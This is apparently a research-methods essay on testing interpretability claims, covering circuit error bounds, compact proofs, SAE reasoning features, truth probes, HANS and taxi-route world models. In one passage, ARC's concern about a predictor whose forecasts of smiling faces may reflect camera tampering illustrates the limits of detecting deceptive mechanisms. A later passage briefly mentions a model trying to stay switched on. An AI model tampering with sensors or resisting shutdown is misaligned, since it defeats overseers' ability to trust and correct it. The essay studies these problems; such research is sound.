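|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
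| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 95th | 99% | 0.01 | 2,437 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

The sample size of 59 is surprisingly small but easy to check. With a margin of 0.04, k is 0.99 × 59 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59, so the limit is the worst score in the sample. That limit is too low only if all 59 cases fall below the 95th percentile, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. With a margin of 0.01, the limit is the 1,231st of 1,282 scores, with 51 scores above it. The larger sample gives a tighter limit on the same percentile.

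The result holds for any shape of distribution, but it requires independent cases. The million pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 2,000 prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest cautiously counting them as 1,000 samples, which gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01.

A limit on a percentile does not limit the maximum. Suppose a circuit has a divergence of 0.1 on every prompt except one in 10,000, where it is 100. A sample of 1,282 prompts has an 88% chance of containing none of the exceptions. In that case the limit would be 0.1, which is correct for the 95th percentile but a thousandth of the maximum. Finding the exceptions would take a larger sample, and no sample size can rule out rarer ones. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. All the IOI prompts here used one of eight objects, so the circuit might do much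 worse on a ninth.

### Carmichael numbers

Repeating a test on random inputs can fail even when the number of repetitions is unlimited. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, gives an example from number theory in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime:

1. Choose a random whole number a smaller than n.
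2. Calculate the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n.
3. If the remainder is a, then n passes.

Every prime passes for every a, while most other numbers fail quickly. For example, when n = 15 and a = 2, dividing 2^15 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2. If a number that isn't prime passes for one a, trying another usually exposes it.

But 561 is 3 × 11 × 17 and passes for every a. It is the smallest Carmichael number, a number that is not prime but always passes. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560 (561 − 1). A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself. A number can therefore pass for either reason, and no choice of a can show which.

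Only 43 numbers below a million are Carmichael numbers, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 96% chance of containing none. A researcher who tested only such a sample could easily conclude that the Fermat test detects primes. ARC points out that this rarity doesn't prevent mistakes if someone then searches for a number that passes the test and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well end at a Carmichael number.

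The Rabin–Miller test solves the problem by checking intermediate steps of nearly the same calculation. With a = 2 and n = 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, as it might for a prime. Halving the exponent gives 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves 67, so 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 is not prime.

Drawing more IOI prompts from the same templates is like running the Fermat primality test with more values of a. ARC is concerned about a model that predicts what sensors will show. The model may predict smiling faces because people will be happy or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. ARC hopes that an efficient test can always tell sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart, and it knows of no clear counterexample. But it gives only about a 20% chance that some version of this claim is both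 true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Mathematicians had to discover the better primality tests, and nobody knows how to derive them automatically from the Fermat test.

### Proofs that cover every input

A researcher can avoid the limits of sampling by running the model on every input, if there are few enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how models work to cover every input with less computation than running them all. They trained small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Their explanation was that the single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

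The proofs calculate a minimum accuracy from the network's weights by assuming that every part the explanation leaves out does as much damage as it could. Ordinary ablation replaces those parts with average or random values, so their errors can cancel.

Running every input gave an accuracy of 99.92% and took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of the explanation guaranteed 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. A still shorter proof, which relied on more of the explanation, guaranteed only 70.2%. The shorter proof replaces more of the network with the explanation, so its guarantee drops further wherever the explanation is inexact. Judging a proof requires considering both its length and the accuracy it guarantees, because running every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network.

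### The dispute over group operations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to compare rival accounts of one kind of network. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects, x and y, and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements, combined in this way, form what mathematicians call a group.

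Chughtai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the network represents x and y as matrices and multiplies them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same task and argued instead that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes called cosets. One coset might contain every rearrangement that moves the first object to the third place. In their account, the neurons then rule out classes of answers until the right one remains.

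Wu, Jaburi and colleagues connected the two accounts by finding a small set of vectors that the network's matrices merely shuffle. They call this a ρ-set, where ρ (rho) stands for the matrix representation. In the main example, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and rearranging the objects shuffles the vectors in the same way. If a network follows the ρ-set account exactly, its score for an answer z depends only on what remains of z after undoing x and y. Nothing remains for the right answer, so all inputs are equivalent and checking one is enough.

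Real networks follow the account only approximately, so the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. For each input, calculate the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong one in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's deviations could take away from this margin.
4. Count the inputs on which some margin must remain.

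If the margin is 5 and the deviations could reduce it by at most 3, the real network must give the right answer. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof doesn't show whether the network's answer is right.

The researchers trained 100 networks and tried proofs based on the coset and ρ-set accounts. The matrix account had not explained how the network performs the multiplication.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
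|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from cosets | 0% | not reported |

The 50.4% average is also misleading, because most networks had a guarantee close to either 100% or 0%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Many of the others did not fit the ρ-set account. In some, a vector that should have been the same for every neuron in a group varied, and others lacked some of the neurons that the account requires. The 55% of networks that remained after excluding these had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

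The failed proofs helped find counterexamples that simpler checks had missed. All 100 networks had the single-neuron properties that the two earlier accounts described, so checking only for these would not have separated the networks that fit the ρ-set account from those that don't.

The ρ-set account also explains the older puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second. A circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the first representation takes 25 neurons and the second takes 100.

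The coset account's score of 0% is weaker evidence against it, because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything an account leaves open. The researchers acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The ρ-set account implies the coset pattern, so the coset account seems incomplete rather than wrong.

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with a series of interventions, but these had not settled the dispute. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. Passing these tests was therefore not strong evidence for the account, although failing them could have counted against it.

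### How far proofs have scaled

The networks in both studies have a single layer. In deeper networks, small unexplained errors become a serious problem because a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After 12 layers, the limit on the error is

0.01 × (2¹² − 1) = 40.95

even if the actual error stays tiny. Gross and colleagues identified this as a key obstacle.

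Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to derive a proof from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting limits were informative for single MLP layers but not for the full model. The method is not yet practical for large models.

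Other researchers have proved narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) connects a vision network and its circuit to the same input and uses a verification program to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small region around chosen images. Circuits from sampling-based methods failed under extremely small changes to the input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends observations about a transformer's attention from one input to a region around it. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) replaces blocks of language models as large as Llama-3.2-3B (about three billion parameters) with simpler substitutes and certifies limits on the error, but these limits are relative to a chosen distribution of prompts.

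In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit determines whether a single or double quotation mark should close a quotation, and the proof covers 1,280 listed prompts. To make the proof possible, Somani had to change the model's normalisation, activation function and attention, and replace part of the circuit with a short program. The proof therefore applies to the modified model, not the original.

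Before putting in the program, Somani had tried to find circuits that matched the model exactly. A circuit for choosing the type of closing bracket was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A new circuit selected on 512 prompts got 255 of 256 right. The bracket circuit was exact on new prompts only when it included all 144 attention heads, and a circuit that includes them all is nearly useless as an explanation.

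Somani also used a solver, a program that either proves a statement or returns a counterexample, to check a proposed rule for how another circuit tracks quotation marks. The rule agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which they differed. For a quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the rule gave a double quotation mark and the circuit gave a single one.

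## Testing what a neuron, feature or probe represents

Researchers usually decide what a neuron or SAE feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most, or by comparing its average activation on texts with and without some concept. Both methods can mislead because a concept rarely occurs alone. Reasoning is accompanied by words such as "wait" and "therefore", and true statements tend to be more plausible than false ones. A neuron or feature that responds only to those words, or only to plausibility, will pass both checks.

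In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron could suggest one clear concept in one collection of texts and a quite different concept in another. Reading more top sentences from the first collection would only have made researchers more confident in the first concept.

A feature may respond to the structure of a text rather than to particular words. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examines SAE features that separate good from bad reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the lexical content barely changed the separation, while three structural cues (length, a closed block and a boxed answer) recovered most of it. Much of the apparent difference in reasoning was therefore a difference in whether the solution was complete.

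### Features for reasoning

Several groups have looked for SAE features behind the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many language models write before they answer. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, chose features that respond to words associated with reasoning. Adding these features' directions to the model's activations (steering) raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and lengthened the reasoning by 20.5%. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) started from features that make keywords for particular strategies more likely, and reports a 7-percentage-point gain in accuracy. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied a few features from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one, which made the model assign the answer a higher probability.

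Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to its cues. They used six open models and two collections of reasoning, one of mathematics and one of general questions. Ordinary web text served as the comparison. They cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

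d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The top 100 features in each configuration became the candidates. In the main experiments their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, which is medium to large by convention. If both distributions were bell curves of equal width, a d of 1 would mean that a random reasoning text activates the feature more than a random ordinary text 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues calculated this share directly in one configuration, where it averaged 67%.

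They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. It responds reliably to reasoning and much less to other text.
2. It does not respond to other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning.
3. It keeps responding when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

Selection by Cohen's d addresses only the first of these.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features for cues. They model an activation as a fixed cue direction plus a part that varies with the phrasing and spreads over many directions. In their model, an SAE with penalty λ shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose the cue has size 1, the varied part has a total size of about 1 spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.5. The cue shrinks to 0.75. The varied part is typically 0.1 in each direction, so most of it falls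 below the cutoff of 0.25, and by their formula at most 1.4% of its squared size remains. However, the model assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a network had a single direction for, say, abandoning a failed approach, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as a cue.

### Token injection

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or inserting a common three-token phrase. For each candidate, they compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without and kept the largest d among the eight methods. They called a candidate "token-driven" if its d was at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" if it was at least 0.5, "weakly token-driven" if it was at least 0.2, and "context-dependent" otherwise.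 They ran the next test on the context-dependent candidates, using a sample of 20 if there were more than that.

| | 14 main configurations | 8 further configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates affected by injection | 45% to 90% | 43% to 96% |
| Remaining features examined | 248 | 126 |
| Judged genuine | 0 | 0 |

The further configurations cover three other models and two other ways of ranking features.

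The share of affected candidates includes features that moved only slightly. The share with a large effect was between 23% and 66% in the main experiments, and between 1% and 8% in the two Gemma-2 models. Chance is unlikely to explain even the small effects, because with 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. But a feature could shift that much and still respond mainly to something other than the inserted tokens.

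In one configuration, Ma and colleagues compared how strongly the candidate features responded to injected tokens and to real reasoning. Their mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning, so the injected tokens seem to account for almost all of the difference between ordinary text and reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical feature the tokens account for only about a third of the difference. A few very active features probably dominate the mean. This configuration also had the largest share of context-dependent features in the main experiments, so injection may come closer to the full response in other configurations.

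### Searching for counterexamples

For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, propose what the feature detects and then write texts to break the link with reasoning:

1. Gemini reads the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activate it, and states a hypothesis.
2. It writes five texts without reasoning that fit the hypothesis. A text is a false positive if its activation exceeds half of the feature's maximum on reasoning.
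3. It rewords five of the reasoning texts, keeping their meaning. A rewording is a false negative if its activation stays below 5% of that maximum.
4. The process repeats for up to ten rounds, and stops early after three false positives and three false negatives.
5. Gemini weighs all the evidence and classifies the feature.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active when the model planned how to answer a question. Gemini found that the feature detected the phrase "First, I need to". It was also active on a text about a commuter that begins "First, I need to catch my breath", but inactive on rewordings without the phrase.

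Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, and rejected 236 of them with high confidence.

### Could any feature have passed?

Some of the counterexamples depend on a narrow idea of reasoning. In one supposed false positive, somebody works out whether their car tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and comparing the tyres with it. In another, a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. Both are arguably reasoning, and a good planning feature should activate on them. In some of the false negatives, the rewording removes the reasoning. One original text plans how to discuss the ethics of AI, but its rewording only states that biased training data are a risk, so the feature may be correctly inactive.

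Other counterexamples are sound. One feature was active on a description of a commuter catching their breath, which isn't reasoning under any definition. Another was inactive on a rewording that still adds two marbles to seven, step by step. A looser definition of reasoning would therefore remove some of the evidence against these features, but most of the features probably still wouldn't represent reasoning.

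A search for three errors of each kind could also condemn a fairly good feature. Suppose a feature errs on 10% of the texts written to fool it. In ten rounds it faces up to 50 texts of each kind, and the chance of at least three errors of both kinds is about 79%. But such a feature would rarely fail quickly. The chance of three errors of both kinds among the first ten texts of each is about 0.5%, whereas 75% of the features reached the stopping point within two rounds. Most of them must have made errors much more often than that. (These figures cover 153 features, although the main text counts 248. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

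The selection step is a more serious limitation. Imagine a perfect feature for backtracking, which is giving up on one approach and trying another. It has an activation of 1 on the 5% of reasoning texts that contain backtracking and 0 on everything else. Its Cohen's d is

0.05 / √((0.05 × 0.95 + 0) / 2) = 0.32

This is far below the average of the top 100. The feature would also fail another selection rule, which requires a random reasoning text to score higher than a random ordinary text at least 60% of the time. For this feature, the figure is 52.5%, counting ties as half. Ranking by average separation therefore favours whatever is common in reasoning texts, such as stock phrases, and can exclude features for particular kinds of reasoning before testing begins. Cutting the texts to 64 tokens may also exclude features for longer arguments.

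No experiment in the main text or appendices includes a positive control, meaning a feature known to track reasoning. One could train a probe to distinguish reasoning without the usual phrases from the usual phrases without reasoning, then run the same search on it. If this probe also failed, the finding that none of the 248 features passed would be weak evidence about SAEs in particular.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over a passage instead of on single tokens. After they removed the cue words from reasoning texts, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the backtracking, compared with under 5% for two token-level SAEs. The 66% figure does not account for false alarms, but it suggests that reasoning can be detected without its cues, and that the failures in Ma and colleagues' study may partly be due to SAEs that encode one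 token at a time.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They have not ruled out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, information about reasoning that is spread over many features, or a nonlinear representation.

The earlier steering results could also hold even if the features represent only words. Amplifying a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, which might lead it to check its work. Ma and colleagues' own steering experiment adds little evidence. They amplified three features, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably damaged the model.

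Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they would have a fair objection. Ma and colleagues used an SAE from the original study but chose features from it by Cohen's d, so the test may not cover the features that the study had singled out.

### Truth and plausibility

Probes for truth have a similar problem. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and the probe then separates true from false statements about new cities. "Paris" and "France" occur together far more often than "Paris" and "Japan", so a probe that detects familiar pairs would do just as well. Testing the probe on negated statements such as "Paris is not in France" can distinguish the two explanations, because that statement is false but contains a familiar pair.

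| Statement | Truth | A truth probe answers | A familiarity probe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True | True |
| Paris is in Japan | False | False | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | False | True |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | True | False |

If 90% of the statements in a mixed test set contain no negation, the familiarity probe scores 90% and looks like a slightly noisy truth probe, but it scores 0% on the negated statements alone.

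Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that probes trained on affirmative statements generalised poorly to negated ones. But some truth probes track more than plausibility. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark included negated statements for which the true ones tended to be less likely text than the false ones. Probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did poorly at detecting truth, while training on statements together with their opposites helped truth probes generalise.

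Another test is to keep a statement's truth fixed and make its wording less familiar. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues did this in *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (2025), using changes such as typos and rewordings on four families of models. The less the statements resembled the models' training text, the worse the probes separated true from false. The probes may have relied partly on familiarity, or the models may have failed to understand the garbled sentences. Asking the model whether each altered statement is true would help tell these explanations apart.

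A truth probe could pass a test that uses only negation by detecting familiar word pairs and reversing its answer when a statement contains "not". A better test set would also include plausible falsehoods without negation, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and surprising truths. Researchers can measure plausibility as the probability the model assigns to a statement, choose pairs of true and false statements in which the false one is more probable, and report accuracy on those pairs separately. They should also check that the model answers the underlying questions correctly, because otherwise a probe that correctly detects whether the model represents a statement as true will be scored as wrong whenever the model is mistaken.

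### Descriptions that fit several features

With thousands of features to label, researchers often use language models both to write the labels and to check them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a common method in which one model writes a description of a feature and another uses it to predict whether the feature will be active on new texts. Chanin ran this test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The average score was 0.839, and if two SAEs are each tested once, their scores must differ by more than about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The score is therefore fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check its validity because the features in the artificial SAEs, though known, don't correspond to concepts that a description could name.

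A description can get a high score on easy cases and still be wrong. *Beyond Token Scale* scores each description by combining the share r⁺ of active texts that it matches with the share r⁻ of inactive texts that it rejects:

I = 2 r⁺ r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

Suppose a feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", but its description is "step-by-step reasoning". If the active texts are chains of thought and the inactive ones are ordinary web pages, the description matches all the active texts and none of the inactive ones, so I = 1. If the inactive texts are instead chains of thought without the phrase, the description wrongly matches all of them too, so I = 0. These inactive texts are hard negatives, which resemble the active texts but lack what the feature detects.

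Even an accurate description may fit several features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, discusses a test for "descriptive collision", in which researchers check whether a description also fits unrelated features. Ma and colleagues' appendix contains a possible example. Gemini described features 13167 and 4010 of the same SAE in almost the same words, as detectors of "First, I need to" that are active on the word "I". Either the SAE has two features for one phrase, or the descriptions miss a difference. Texts on which only one of the features is active might show which is true, but scoring each description on both features wouldn't.

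Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a feature's description weakly supported if it is based only on selected examples. They consider successful predictions on new positive and negative texts moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

Researchers sometimes credit an SAE with a concept if one of its directions lies close to the concept's direction in the model, but the matching feature may not be active when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested such matches in a toy network with known features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 matched features were never active when their concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. One cause is that the usual measure of closeness ignores sign. A network can store two concepts as opposite directions,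 and an SAE feature for one then counts as a perfect match for the other, although it is active only for the first. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a few directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

### Correlation and effect

A feature whose activity correlates with a concept may have little effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature that ranked highest for this task barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much.

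Observing a model on natural prompts provably can't, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. For instance, suppose two activations always have the same value on natural prompts. Both then correlate equally with the output, whichever one the model uses. Changing only the first would reveal which one it uses, but no natural prompt does that.

Gradients can predict an intervention's effect much better than a linear probe can. The estimated effect is the average of Δ · ∇F over the prompts, where Δ is the change the intervention makes to the activations and ∇F is the gradient of the output. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scores low partly because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when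 the ablated feature is active only earlier in the prompt.

A successful intervention can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2024 case in which Makelov and colleagues patched a direction with two parts. One part correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching passed the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer by a route the model had not been using.

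### Screening thousands of features

Testing many features also produces false discoveries by chance. If an SAE has 32,000 features and none is related to sentiment, a test at the 5% level will flag about 1,600 of them. Ma and colleagues divided their significance threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) when selecting candidates, so the link between those features and reasoning texts is probably not due to chance. But a feature that responds to the word "wait" can pass the test after any such correction, because it really is more active on reasoning texts.

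The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, which can be too strict for exploration. Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with "knockoffs", artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones but carry no further information about the label:

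1. Create a knockoff for each real feature.
2. Train one classifier on the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight to get W.
4. Select the features with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest threshold that satisfies the condition below.

(1 + number with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ q

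A feature unrelated to the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a q of 10%. The method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. For the condition to hold, at most 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

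More than 10% of the 129 selected features could be false, contrary to Enkhbayar's conclusion, because the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated experiments, not to each one. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because other features carry the same information. The 10% limit also holds only if the knockoffs have the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, but SAE features are often zero, and one of the ten highest-ranked was active in only 5% of cases. Even with perfect knockoffs, the method would test only whether a feature helps predict the label, so a feature for the word "awful" could pass without representing sentiment more generally.

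Selecting features and then measuring them on the same data exaggerates their success even further. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, good and bad reasoning formed clear clusters when the researchers used only the features they had selected for separating the two groups. The score was 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation, but it was 0.005 with all the features. Measuring the selected features on new data would remove this exaggeration.

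Checking results as they arrive, and stopping once they look convincing, also makes false discoveries more likely. A sequential test accounts for this. It tracks the likelihood ratio between two claims, A and B, as the cases come in. If B is true, the chance that the ratio in favour of A ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the test continues. To keep the chance of any false discovery among 32,000 features at 5%, the ratio has to reach 640,000, or about 13.4 nats. That takes about five cases per feature if A and B predict success rates of 0.95 and 0.05, but about 6,700 if they predict 0.90 and 0.88.

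When testing the claim that a feature represents reasoning, the choice of alternative explanation matters more than the number of features. If the alternative is that the feature has no connection with reasoning, a feature for the word "wait" will eventually pass the test. If the alternative is that the feature responds to the word "wait", a few texts that contain the word without reasoning, or reasoning without the word, should be enough to reject the claim.

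## Testing why a model behaves as it does

People explain a model's behaviour by attributing it to an ability (it understands the sentence), a world model (it has learned how a city or a solar system works) or a motive (it tries to stay switched on). Usually a more mundane explanation also fits the behaviour. To decide between them, researchers can keep the setting that produces the behaviour and change only what the explanations disagree about. This applies the rule for choosing discriminating cases to the model as a whole.

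### Sentences that share their words

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right by using the grammar, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) separated these explanations with pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second but doesn't imply it.

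The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs and covers three shortcuts. A model using them would label the second sentence as following from the first if its words all occur in the first, if they occur there as an unbroken sequence, or if they form a complete grammatical unit there. Each shortcut gives the right answer for half of its pairs. BERT, one of the four models in the study, was trained for the task on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, and scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut gave the right answer.

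| Shortcut | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is right | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken sequence | 99% | 4% |
| Complete unit | 98% | 16% |

BERT nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first, so it was not guessing, even though its six scores average about 55%. A model that guessed would score about 50% in every cell. The MNLI training set did little to discourage BERT's answer, since it contains 2,158 examples that support the same-words shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. The shortcut is therefore right on 89% of these examples.

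Difficulty alone doesn't explain why BERT's errors on the HANS pairs were so one-sided. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on a sample of the pairs, but they did about equally well when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it didn't (77%).

BERT scored 100% in all six cells after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, so its earlier scores don't show that it was incapable of the task. It may have partly memorised the templates, though. When the researchers withheld some templates from training, BERT scored 98% on pairs like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", but 0% on sentences in the passive. HANS is therefore better evidence about what BERT had learned from MNLI than about what it could learn. Larger models released since 2019 generally make far fewer of these errors, so HANS is now more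 useful as an example of the method than as a measure of ability.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model that predicts the next turn of a taxi ride might have learned a street map, or only which turns tend to follow which. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between Manhattan intersections. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and a compass direction for every turn. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths computed after randomly changing the street lengths ("noisy"), and a third on random walks.

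All three models passed the usual test of whether they had learned the map, because nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible at the given intersection. This test is weak, as a simple game shows. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

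Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If the routes lead to different places, some continuation must be possible after one and not the other, although the difference may appear only several turns later. This gives two tests:

- **Compression:** does the model accept the same continuations after two routes that end in the same place?
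- **Distinction:** does it accept different continuations after routes that end in different places, and are they the right ones? Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that the model makes.

A perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
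|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other valid ones. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the shortest-path model's share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes average about 38 turns, and around 32% of rides that long would contain at least one detour. If the test rides were about as long, most rides with a detour must have failed. The random-walk model was much more robust, and 74% of its rides were valid even when the chance of a detour was 75%.

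Finally, they drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's rides. It included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct rides at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those rides was much more accurate. They concluded that the model's errors came from an incoherent map rather than a few slips on a good one.

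### A good map and a lost driver

The comparison rules out random errors, but a model with the right map could still make systematic ones if it tracked its location incorrectly. It would then give directions that are correct from a different corner.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for this inside the random-walk model. They averaged the model's activations at each intersection and used these averages to identify the taxi's position in new rides. The method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. They could also predict from the activations which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy at intersections they had not used to fit the predictor.

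To check that the model uses this information, they edited the position. They chose cases in which the taxi was one turn from its destination, then replaced the direction for its current intersection with the direction for another intersection, also one turn away but on a different side. The model then chose the turn that would be right from the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with randomly chosen intersections. (The same 200 cases had served to tune the strength of the edit. Across nearly 25,000 cases, it worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections.)

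Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's errors to crowding. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations, so a wrong intersection can become the most active when the signal for the current position is weak. The signal is especially weak late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Training rides were rarely in that situation because they started about 9 turns from their destination, whereas the rides used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 turns away.

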